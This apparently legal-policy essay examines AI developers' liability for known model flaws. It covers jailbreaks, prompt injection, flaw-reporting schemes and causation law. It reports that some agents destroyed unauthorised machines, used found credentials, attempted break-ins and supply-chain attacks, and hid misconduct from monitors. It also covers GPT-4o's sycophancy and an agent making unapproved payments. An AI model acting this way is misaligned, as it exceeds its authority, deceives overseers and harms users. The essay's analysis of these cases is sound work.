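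Suppose a developer removes material about cyberattacks from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test falls from 90% to 80%. If the developer's previous model had scored 35%, the removal would undo less than a fifth of the improvement, and the new model would still be much better at hacking than the old one.

Writing software and attacking it probably require many of the same skills, so a developer can't remove all of a model's hacking ability without also making it a much worse programmer. Reducing that ability also makes the model less useful to people who use it to defend their own systems.

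Removal may work better for narrower knowledge. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers can filter data on dangerous biology out of the training set. It found this filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone later trained the model on the missing data. A group with the right data and enough skill might therefore undo the fix, but a casual user probably couldn't.

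A court would ask how much the removal lowered the chance of harm, which a benchmark score doesn't measure directly. The drop from 90% to 80% could matter a great deal if the lost tasks were the ones attackers most needed, or hardly at all if they weren't. AISI has warned that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Because the risk is irreversible, a developer has good reason to find out which tasks the removal affected before publishing the weights.

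### Prompt injection

Developers have made rapid progress against prompt injection. In one of OpenAI's older tests, which used known attacks on search and other tools, GPT-5.1 resisted 42.3% of the attacks, GPT-5.4 69.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 91.0%. OpenAI has since stopped using the test because recent models do so well on it.

An agent often can't avoid these attacks by ignoring text from strangers, because its task requires reading web pages and messages. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in OpenAI's newer test, so about two in every 1,000 succeeded. An attacker can put the same hidden instruction on a website that thousands of agents visit. Gray Swan's higher success rates suggest that an attacker can also keep changing the instruction until it works.

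A company can reduce the damage without making the model any harder to fool, for instance by having the agent ask the user before spending money. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98% on following its confirmation rules for financial transactions. Ordinary software that blocked each payment until the user pressed a button would be more reliable, because it wouldn't depend on the model's behaviour. If a company knows its agent is vulnerable and omits such a simple precaution, victims have a strong negligence claim even though nobody can make the agent immune.

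### Alignment failures

Alignment failures are harder to fix because there is often no single trick to block. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that the model more often took serious actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one case, a user authorised it to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). When it couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, shut down their active processes and may have destroyed unsaved work. In another case, it found login credentials stored on a computer and used them without permission.

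OpenAI thinks such behaviour comes from eagerness to finish the task and from reading users' instructions too permissively. It released the model with advice to supervise long coding jobs, noted that the behaviour was rare overall, and called reducing it a major research focus for future models. It had no patch comparable to the ones it made for jailbreaks.

The next model, Astra, was better than Sol in several respects. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the attack on Hugging Face, which gave a model a very hard task and the chance to break into the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to break in in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did.

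Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to Astra's system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. On 28 September, AISI reported that in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than previous OpenAI models did.

The two findings are compatible because the tests measured different behaviour. Together, they make it hard to call an alignment failure fixed. A developer can show that a model has stopped misbehaving in one kind of situation and may learn weeks later that it misbehaves more in another.

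Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor than Sol's because it less often includes anything incriminating. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical commentary, describes the combination of fewer attempts at misconduct and better concealment as "exactly the scary combination". The evidence for concealment comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so it shows more about what Astra can do than what it tends to do. Still, if a model can hide its misconduct, a fall in detected misconduct is weaker evidence that the flaw has been fixed.

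Some failures depend as much on a model's surroundings as on the model itself. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test in July 2026 in which agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. Its technical paper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two cyber challenges, with no known resulting harm. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and approached the maintainer of an open-source project as part of an attempted supply-chain attack.

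GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the unsanctioned actions. OpenAI notes that the agents had a list of systems they could attack but no explicit rules about using the internet, and AISI accepts that this may have contributed. Anthropic investigated four earlier incidents in which another evaluator had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Clear instructions and a properly isolated network might have prevented much of this, and they are far easier to provide than a perfectly aligned model.

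### Restriction and delay

A developer that can't remove a flaw can often still reduce the harm. It can limit what an agent is allowed to do, require human approval, monitor the agent's actions or give the riskiest functions only to customers it has checked. OpenAI combined several of these measures for Astra. Its monitor can pause a task that looks unauthorised and prompt the user to review it, or stop the task if the customer is using the model through other software. Withholding the whole model is therefore rarely the only reasonable precaution for a hosted service.

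These measures suit negligence law fairly well. A court could ask whether an approval step or a lower spending limit would have prevented enough harm to justify the inconvenience. It wouldn't need to ask whether the company had completely stopped the model from making unauthorised transactions. A rule that barred release until the flaw was completely fixed would work badly in the same case.

Delaying a release makes sense when the company can use the time to reduce the risk. Suppose the company in the launch example has no fix for its jailbreak. A four-week delay would cost $6 million and give its engineers an even chance of finding a cheap fix that lowers the risk from 3% to 1%. On average the delay would prevent $10 million of harm, so a careful company would wait. If the chance of success were only one in four, the delay would prevent $5 million of harm on average, less than it costs,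 and the company could reasonably launch on time unless a 3% risk was too high to accept at all.

Delaying a release can also harm the people it is meant to protect. OpenAI argued in July that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing software weaknesses than at exploiting them in real attacks, so broad access would help defenders more than attackers. It was less confident about Astra, which it judged capable of attacking well-protected systems without human guidance. It therefore gave Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. This lets some defenders start repairing their systems while the company keeps working on the safeguards.

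OpenAI's pauses would also weaken a competitor's claim in court that no serious developer could realistically stop. OpenAI went two weeks without some of its most important training runs and delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several more weeks, but still launched the model in early September.

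## What counts as known, and would the rule discourage testing?

A developer that finds a flaw may have to pay for a fix, delay its launch, or explain in court why it did neither. Developers can avoid the expense and the delay, and possibly the explanation in court, by never looking for flaws. A rule about known flaws therefore has to define knowledge in a way that doesn't reward developers for not looking. Makers of ordinary software have spent decades working out how to name, score and report flaws, and AI developers have only recently started to copy them.

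### Names and scores for software flaws

A serious flaw in ordinary software usually gets a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). One of the worst, Log4Shell, was in a component that many Java programs use to log their activity. It let attackers run almost any code on an affected system, and its number is CVE-2021-44228, according to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* The number helps to establish what a company knew, because if a customer asks a supplier whether it has fixed CVE-2021-44228, there is no doubt about which flaw the customer means.

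Many flaws also get a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Log4Shell scored 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the score doesn't show whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected computers. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, has stopped using CVSS to set repair deadlines and now uses a procedure that considers each flaw's circumstances. Another system estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A court would need both measures, because CVSS roughly corresponds to L in the Hand formula, the size of the loss, and the 30-day estimate to P, its probability.

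In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and waits, traditionally for up to a few months, before publishing it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has organised this since 1988. It receives reports, helps affected companies agree on fixes, and then publishes an advisory. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar system for jailbreaks, partly because it would stop any single company from suppressing a finding indefinitely.

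Jailbreaks are harder to catalogue than software vulnerabilities. A CVE number normally refers to a defect in particular versions of a program, and a patch removes the defect. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests, so people can reasonably disagree about whether a variation is a new jailbreak or the old one.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, the industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's partners in the project include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale's five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

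Graders score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort, and how little skill with AI models, an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

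If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise, graders add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it if, for example, the jailbroken model had found a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if the jailbreak was much more dangerous when combined with another.

One of Anthropic's examples imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell. In December 2021, assuming that no other tool could find the flaw, this would have given an attacker a major new ability, and graders would have gone on to score the other three criteria. If someone used the same jailbreak today, the model would find a flaw that every scanner already detects. The capability gain would be zero and the result CJS-0, even if the jailbreak was public and worked first time. The model does the same thing in both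 cases, but the tools available to everyone else have improved. (Log4Shell's own CVSS score is still 10, because CVSS rates the flaw in the software and not what the jailbreak adds.)

At the other end of the scale, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks counts as CJS-4, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026).

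A court that used the scale should go by a jailbreak's severity when the company launched its model, since that is when the company decided to take the risk. A jailbreak that was critical at launch might be CJS-0 by the time of the trial because competitors' models had caught up.

The discoverability criterion could also mislead a court. A technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so the jailbreak in the launch example could score zero because only the company's own testers know about it. But if they found it in an afternoon, a criminal might find it too. The court would need to consider how hard the jailbreak was to find, not just how well the company had kept it secret.

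Resilient Cyber adds that the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot, a difference the four criteria don't cover. The newsletter's author also doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it grades, and would prefer to move the work to an independent body such as OWASP. OWASP, a software security organisation, is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, including misaligned agents. The author is a founding member of that project and so has some stake in where the work goes.

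Different scales can weight the same fact very differently. Mozilla's bug-reporting programme for AI, 0DIN, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. Under the formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a quarter of the score depends on the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak affects. A jailbreak that works on the models of only one company out of five loses two points for that alone, however dangerous the answers are. This weighting is sensible for deciding which jailbreaks threaten the whole industry, but the banks in the launch example would lose just as much to a jailbreak that worked on a single company's model.

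### Getting a report to the company

An outsider who finds a jailbreak may have trouble reporting it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Eight systems coordinated with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models plausibly had the same flaw.

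Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher must be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless the company consents to disclosure. OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

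Developers also grade the reports they receive, often against unpublished criteria. They like to advertise how well their models withstand outside attack, so they have a reason to grade a successful jailbreak as minor. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

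Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting vulnerabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the alternatives in Google's products, where users can give an answer a thumbs-down or report it as illegal. Neither option lets users describe how a jailbreak works, so they can't use them to report it as a named flaw.

xAI did provide an email address for safety problems. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

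A company that receives a report under a confidentiality agreement still knows about the flaw, and a court can still order it to produce the report. The agreement matters more for other companies. If a jailbreak works on five companies' models and the researcher can tell only one of them, the other four can truthfully say that nobody warned them.

FLARE-AI, released on 1 July 2026, is meant to fix this by letting someone write a single report and send it to everyone affected. The person first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system directs them to the authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The report has six required fields and up to 30 in all, in a standard format that other organisations' software can read.

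The system could eventually give AI flaws a record like the one software flaws already have. CERT/CC's staff will review the reports it receives and contact affected companies where necessary, and can issue CVE numbers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. But Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, describe FLARE-AI as a demo that delivers reports to only a few organisations. It also doesn't store reports centrally, which protects details of unfixed flaws from theft. However, a researcher who may later need to prove what a company knew will have to keep a copy of the report and evidence of its delivery.

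### Three tests of knowledge

The strictest test for victims to meet is actual knowledge, meaning that someone at the company really knew about the flaw. A second test adds any flaw that someone had properly reported to the company, whether or not anyone read the report. A third adds constructive knowledge, which covers flaws that reasonable testing would have revealed. The tests give different answers in cases like these:

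| Before the launch | Actual knowledge | Plus reports received | Plus constructive knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's testers write up a jailbreak | Known | Known | Known |
| A researcher emails the company a jailbreak and nobody reads it | Not known | Known | Known |
| A standard test would have found the jailbreak, but nobody ran it | Not known | Not known | Known |
| Testers feel uneasy about the model but can't say why | Not known | Not known | Depends on what a reasonable company would have looked into |

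Actual knowledge is the natural test for punishment, and courts already require something close to it for punitive damages. It is a weaker basis for deciding who gets compensated, because victims' losses are the same whether or not the company knew. Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in their work, so executives can't avoid the rule by saying that only the testers knew. But automation is making this test harder to apply. If an automated search for jailbreaks records a successful attack in a log that no employee opens, it is unclear whether anyone "knows" about it.

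If a report counted as knowledge, the company that received Barton-Cooper's email couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody had read it. But AI makes it easy to write thousands of plausible false reports, so the rule should cover only those with enough detail for the company to reproduce the flaw, and should allow a reasonable time to check them. It would also have to require developers to publish an address for reports, because otherwise a company could avoid knowledge by not having one.

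Existing law already recognises constructive knowledge. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court treated a drug company that should have known of a danger the same as one that did know. The European directive is stricter still, because its state-of-the-art defence covers only defects that nobody could have discovered.

The main danger of this test is that courts might apply it too broadly. Resilient Cyber describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. Every developer therefore knows that its model has some jailbreak. If that were enough, every jailbreak would count as known. Courts should instead ask whether reasonable testing would have found the particular jailbreak or one very like it. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 very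 cheaply, so a company that missed one of those would have a poor excuse. It would have a better excuse for missing a jailbreak that only a government team with inside information could find.

### The 2025 sycophancy release

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, fuelled their anger, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company had seen before the release.

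The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and decided to launch. Within two days of finishing the rollout, it could see that something was wrong, and it began restoring the old version the next day.

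OpenAI probably didn't have actual knowledge of this flaw. The testers hadn't described anything that a colleague could reproduce, measure or fix, so there was no named flaw. For the same reason, their comments would not count as a report received.

A victim would have a better argument under constructive knowledge. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. A reasonable company in that position might have spent a few days finding out why its experts were uneasy. OpenAI could reply that testers often dislike something about a new model, and that the warning looks much clearer in hindsight.

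If courts treated any unease among testers as knowledge of a flaw, companies would have a reason to stop asking testers for their impressions, or to ask for them only in conversation. A better rule would treat unease as a reason to investigate. The company would then be liable for a flaw only if a reasonable investigation would have found it.

After the episode, OpenAI said it would block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability based on qualitative evidence, even when its measurements looked good. It also admitted that launching had been "the wrong call". Victims might want to use both statements in court. American courts generally don't accept improvements made after an accident as proof of carelessness, but that rule doesn't clearly protect a published admission. Because of that risk, a cautious lawyer might advise the next company to say less about what went wrong.

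### Why a company might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is serious enough that lawsuits can't be the main way of governing advanced AI. Companies already have a commercial reason not to look for dangers in their products, since bad results can damage their reputations, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives them another. A company that tests thoroughly can point to its diligence, but its records may also help victims show that the product caused their injuries and that the company should pay punitive damages because it knew of the risk.

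Manufacturers of other dangerous products face the same temptation, but many also answer to regulators who can demand tests and disclosures. AI developers have faced much less of this pressure. Because so much of the expertise on advanced AI is inside a few companies, the rest of society depends on them to discover what can go wrong.

The launch example shows how much depends on what counts as knowledge. Suppose the company doesn't yet know whether its model has the jailbreak. There is a 50% chance that it does, and a $1 million test would find it. Including the 50% chance of needing the $8 million fix, testing costs the company $5 million on average. This is worthwhile for society because it prevents an average of $10 million in harm, half of the $20 million that the fix prevents when the jailbreak exists.

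If victims always win and collect in full whenever the rule entitles them to, the company faces these average costs:

| | Launch without testing | Test, and fix the jailbreak if it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, counting only actual knowledge | Nothing | $5 million |
| Negligence, counting constructive knowledge | $15 million | $5 million |
| Strict liability | $20 million | $15 million |

If only actual knowledge counts, the company saves $5 million by staying ignorant. If constructive knowledge counts, ignorance costs it $15 million, which is half of the $30 million in expected damages from an unfixed jailbreak, so it runs the test. (The strict liability figures are higher because the company also pays for the 1% risk that remains when the model has no such jailbreak or the company has fixed it.)

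Counting reports as well as actual knowledge would make little difference here. Suppose that if the jailbreak exists, there is a one-in-five chance that an outsider reports it before launch. A company that didn't test would then expect to spend $800,000 on the fix, still far less than $5 million.

Constructive knowledge doesn't require a company to run every possible test. With these figures, the expected benefit to society of finding and fixing the jailbreak exceeds the test's $1 million cost only if the chance that the jailbreak exists is more than about 8%. Below that, a court should not blame the company for skipping the test.

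Victims would also have to be able to prove what the missing test would have shown. If they won fewer than a third of their cases, skipping the test would cost the company less than $5 million on average and would again be the cheaper choice. Clearer industry testing standards would help, because victims could point to a specific test that other developers ran.

If a ban on releasing models with known flaws counts only actual knowledge, it gives companies an even stronger reason not to test. Suppose nobody could fix the jailbreak, and the company expected to earn $15 million from the launch. It could legally launch without running the test. Running it would cost the company $1 million plus a 50% chance of losing the $15 million, or $8.5 million on average.

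Under strict liability, the company would pay regardless of what it knew, and the table shows that testing would save it $5 million. Ramakrishnan thinks this would solve only part of the problem. Evidence that the company knew about a danger could still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Evidence that its model could cause a particular harm would hurt the company even more than under negligence, because victims would mainly have to prove causation.

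Companies are probably most tempted to avoid testing when a flaw has no good fix, because they can't protect themselves by repairing it. A company can argue that no reasonable precaution was available whether or not it tested for the flaw, but testing gives victims a document that a jury might read as proof of indifference. Many alignment failures have no good fix, so liability may especially discourage research in the areas where developers have the poorest understanding of their models.

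It is hard to tell how much this happens in practice. Ramakrishnan draws mainly on experience with toxic substances and other dangerous products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of liability helps explain why some developers ignore reports of jailbreaks. They cite OpenAI's support for SB 3444 as a sign that developers worry about being sued, but accept that some reports may go unanswered because safety teams are understaffed or disorganised.

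OpenAI and Anthropic test their models extensively and publish many unflattering results, even though negligence law already applies to them. This suggests that the risk of liability is not an overwhelming deterrent to testing, although nobody outside the companies can count the tests they decided not to run. Their behavior is weaker evidence of what they would do if the law counted only actual knowledge, because existing negligence law can also hold a company responsible for what it should have known.

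### Making it safer to look for flaws

The most obvious remedy, an extra penalty for hiding known flaws, could make matters worse by giving companies another reason to avoid finding them. Ramakrishnan avoids this problem by suggesting extra damages for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm they have done, as well as for those that hide it. He also suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for a developer that hurts someone after failing to hire competent, independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk. If the harm was catastrophic, the developer's directors and senior managers could be personally liable.

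Such penalties would have to be large because a company pays them only if a disaster happens and the victims win. Suppose constructive knowledge counts in the launch example, but victims win only a quarter of their cases. Staying ignorant then costs the company $3.75 million on average, less than the $5 million for testing. A penalty would have to add about $333 million to the $1 billion in damages to make ignorance cost as much as testing.

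A company that can't pay the $1 billion won't be deterred by another $333 million. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer facing ruin over one disaster even has a reason to take further risks before the case ends, in the hope of earning enough to survive. Personal liability would give executives more to lose from the first disaster, but it might also make some of them more willing to take further risks afterward.

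Protecting reports from use in court could make companies more willing to write them. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's crash reports out of lawsuits for damages. But if the law gave the same protection to the test report in the launch example, victims might be unable to prove that the company knew about the jailbreak. The company could run the $1 million test, keep the result and skip the $8 million fix. A better rule would protect the report only if the company fixed the flaw, or restricted the model, by a set date.

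The outside researchers who report flaws need a different kind of protection. Trying to get harmful answers out of a model usually violates its developer's terms of use, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that existing promises not to pursue honest researchers may not cover jailbreaks. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) called for legal and practical protection for such researchers, standard reports, and a system for coordinating them. Protecting researchers has few drawbacks for victims, since it leads to more reports and doesn't excuse the company from acting on them. The protection should still exclude people who attack real users or publish dangerous instructions.

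Companies would also have less to fear from reports if the law gave them time to respond. A short grace period is reasonable for a model already in use. If the company in the launch example learned of its jailbreak only after launch, and the extra harm was spread evenly over a year, 30 days without the fix would cause about $1.6 million of expected harm. A critical jailbreak would justify a shorter deadline, or an immediate restriction on the model until it was fixed. There is much less reason for a grace period before launch, because the company chooses the launch date. If the period ran from the day of the report even for unreleased models, a company that received a report on Monday could release the flawed model on Tuesday and be protected for the rest of the period.

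Outside testers make it harder for a developer to lose an unwelcome result, because they have a copy too. They are less useful if the developer chooses them, decides what they can examine and forbids them to tell anyone what they found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let confidentiality agreements cover full prompts and harmful answers, but not the existence of a jailbreak once the company had fixed it or had enough time to do so. The agreements would also let researchers tell governments and other affected developers about a jailbreak immediately.

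Required testing deals most directly with the incentive not to test. If the law made the company in the launch example run the $1 million test, it could not legally stay ignorant, and even a rule limited to actual knowledge would give it a reason to make the fix. Competitors would have to pay for the same test, so testing wouldn't put the careful company at a disadvantage. Ramakrishnan favours this approach, with government officials or independent firms checking that developers test properly. He doubts that changes to liability alone can outweigh the reasons not to test.

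It is hard to decide which tests to require. A list that regulators wrote in early 2025 would probably have included tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks, but not one for sycophancy, which OpenAI itself hadn't thought to include in its own tests. If passing the required tests protected a company from lawsuits, it would have no legal reason to investigate when its own experts said that something felt wrong.

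## Who is responsible when a user, or the model itself, does the harm?

A victim who proves that a developer knew about a flaw must also prove that the flaw led to the harm, which is difficult when a criminal used the model or an AI agent did something nobody had asked for. A court first decides whether the harm would have happened anyway (factual causation). It then decides whether the harm is closely enough connected to what the developer did wrong (proximate cause). Victims usually need to succeed on both, even under strict liability.

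### Attackers who could get help elsewhere

Courts usually decide factual causation by asking whether the harm would have happened if the defendant had behaved properly. The victim loses if there is a more than 50% chance that it would have.

Suppose the company in the launch example leaves the jailbreak unfixed and the disaster happens. The fix would have lowered the risk from 3% to 1%, so it would have prevented about two out of three such disasters. Even with no other evidence, victims could show a 67% chance that the fix would have prevented the disaster.

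The result changes if attackers could easily get the same help from another company's model or a human hacker. The fix might then lower the risk only from 3% to 2.8%, because most of the attackers it stopped would go elsewhere. It would cost $8 million and prevent $2 million of expected harm, so a careful company could skip it. Anthropic made a similar point about Fable 5 when it showed that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

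There is an awkward range between these two cases:

| Risk with the fix | Expected harm prevented | Careless to skip the $8 million fix? | Chance that the fix would have prevented a given disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 million | Yes | 67% |
| 1.8% | $12 million | Yes | 40% |
| 2.8% | $2 million | No | 7% |

If the fix would lower the risk to 1.8%, the company is careless to leave it out, but victims can't show that the fix would probably have saved them. A company that expects to win on causation therefore has no financial reason to make the fix, even though it is worth making.

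Some courts have dealt with this problem in medical cases by compensating people for a lost chance. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), Massachusetts's highest court let a family recover damages for a doctor's late diagnosis, although the patient would probably have died anyway. Under the same rule, victims of the AI attack would recover 40% of their losses. Launching without the fix would then cost the company $12 million on average, so it would spend the $8 million on the fix. Courts have mostly limited this rule to medical cases.

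Better evidence may also settle the matter. If a company hosts its model, its logs might show that the attacker had tried two other models without success, or had used this one only to correct the spelling in an email. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that developers keep tamper-evident records of what users asked for and what agents did, and that courts hold missing records against whoever controlled the logging. Without such a rule, a careless company could improve its chances in court by recording less.

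The argument about substitutes is less attractive when several companies can use it to excuse one another. Suppose two models have the same jailbreak. Fixing either one alone would lower the risk from 3% to 2.8%, but fixing both would lower it to 1%. The two fixes would cost $16 million in total and prevent $20 million of harm, yet each company could correctly say that its own fix would achieve almost nothing unless the other company fixed its model too. A court that considers one defendant at a time might therefore excuse both companies, while a regulator could order both to make the fix.

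### A criminal between the company and the victim

Courts once tended to rule that a careless defendant had not legally caused the harm if someone else's deliberate crime intervened. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), petrol leaked from a railway tank car and a man's match set it alight. Kentucky's highest court ruled that the railway could be liable if he had dropped the match carelessly, but not if he had started the fire on purpose.

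Modern courts are more willing to hold careless defendants liable for harm caused by someone else's crime. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the crime doesn't protect a defendant if its likelihood is part of what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room can't avoid liability for a theft just because the stranger committed it.

A known jailbreak fits this rule well, because the company can't call a crime unforeseeable when its own testers described how someone could commit it. The company could still argue that the harm was of a different kind from what the testers described. If the test report described help with cyberattacks, an attack on banks is within the risk that the company ignored, but the company might not be responsible if someone used the same jailbreak to write a libellous article.

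The fertilizer case, *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives*, is the precedent most favorable to developers. Besides rejecting the design claim, the court held that the Oklahoma City bombers' crime had broken the chain of causation. In its view, the manufacturer had no reason to expect the attack, because making such a bomb was too complicated for all but a few people. That reasoning is harder to apply to a jailbroken model, which can supply the expertise most criminals lack.

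The 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center is closer to the launch example. In 1985 a security unit of the Port Authority, the public agency that owned the building, warned that terrorists could drive a bomb into the underground car park. The agency left the car park open to the public, and a bomb there killed six people. In 2005 a jury found the agency 68% responsible and the bombers 32%. New York's highest court overturned the verdict in 2011 because the agency had governmental immunity for its security decisions. A private AI developer would not normally have that defence.

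Developers may also cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided and abetted a terrorist attack. The companies knew that the Islamic State group used their services, but had not knowingly given substantial help to the attack itself. Aiding and abetting requires more involvement than negligence does, but the case still shows why victims should rely on a specific jailbreak that the developer failed to fix, rather than on its general awareness that criminals use its model.

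Even when a crime doesn't break the chain of causation, jurors may divide responsibility between the criminal and the company. In some states each defendant pays only its own share, and the criminal probably can't pay. In the launch example, the $8 million fix would then be worthwhile for the company only if jurors were likely to assign the company at least 27% of the blame. The volume of the *Restatement (Third)* on dividing liability instead makes a defendant who failed to guard against a specific crime pay the criminal's share too. The European directive likewise doesn't let courts reduce a manufacturer's liability because of a third party's act.

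### When nobody meant any harm

If an AI agent does something harmful on its own, there may be no criminal to blame, so the developer might instead argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. Yao takes this seriously, because the developer doesn't know which plan an agent will choose and the user may not either. Lior has argued that it is enough for alignment failures to be foreseeable as a class. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but thinks it doesn't help a court divide the blame between developer and user.

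A California law, AB 316, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that the system acted autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault.

One of Yao's examples concerns a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Yao would have a court check the logs for four things:

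- whether a human had set an overall goal
- whether the harmful step was a way of pursuing that goal
- whether the agent had permission to take that step
- whether it took a high-risk step without asking for confirmation

The sponsorship was a way of getting to Davos, but the man had never approved it. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor, because the man chose the goal and left the method to the agent. The developer or the business that deployed the agent could be liable for letting it make large financial commitments without a spending limit or a confirmation step. The man might share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to sign contracts.

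Yao compares an agent that abandons the user's goal altogether to an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for leaving the job to pursue private business. An employer isn't liable for what happens on a frolic, so Yao would free the user of liability and make the developer strictly liable for a defective design. American law makes that result harder to reach, because most design-defect claims require a safer alternative. A confirmation step would often qualify, and a developer that already knew its agent exceeded instructions would have trouble explaining why it had omitted one. Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, victims might not need to identify the missing precaution to reach a jury.

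Criminal law has a larger gap, because many crimes require intent, which an AI agent can't legally have. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines an agent that hires people online who unknowingly carry out parts of a crime. The user may have asked for something lawful and the developer may not have known about the agent's behaviour, in which case nobody involved has a guilty mind. Krook proposes strict liability offences for developers whose systems harm the public. Negligence law can already cover some of these cases because it requires carelessness, not intent, and a developer that had recorded the behaviour in its own tests couldn't claim it didn't know.

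Krook describes a real case in which a judge found that a chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for a crime. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." Police caught him with a crossbow. The judge, who sentenced him in 2023, did not consider whether the chatbot's maker was liable.

### The chatbot lawsuits

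*Garcia v. Character Technologies* produced the first important American ruling on these issues. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She alleged that the company's design of the app made him dependent on it and exposed him to sexual conversations.

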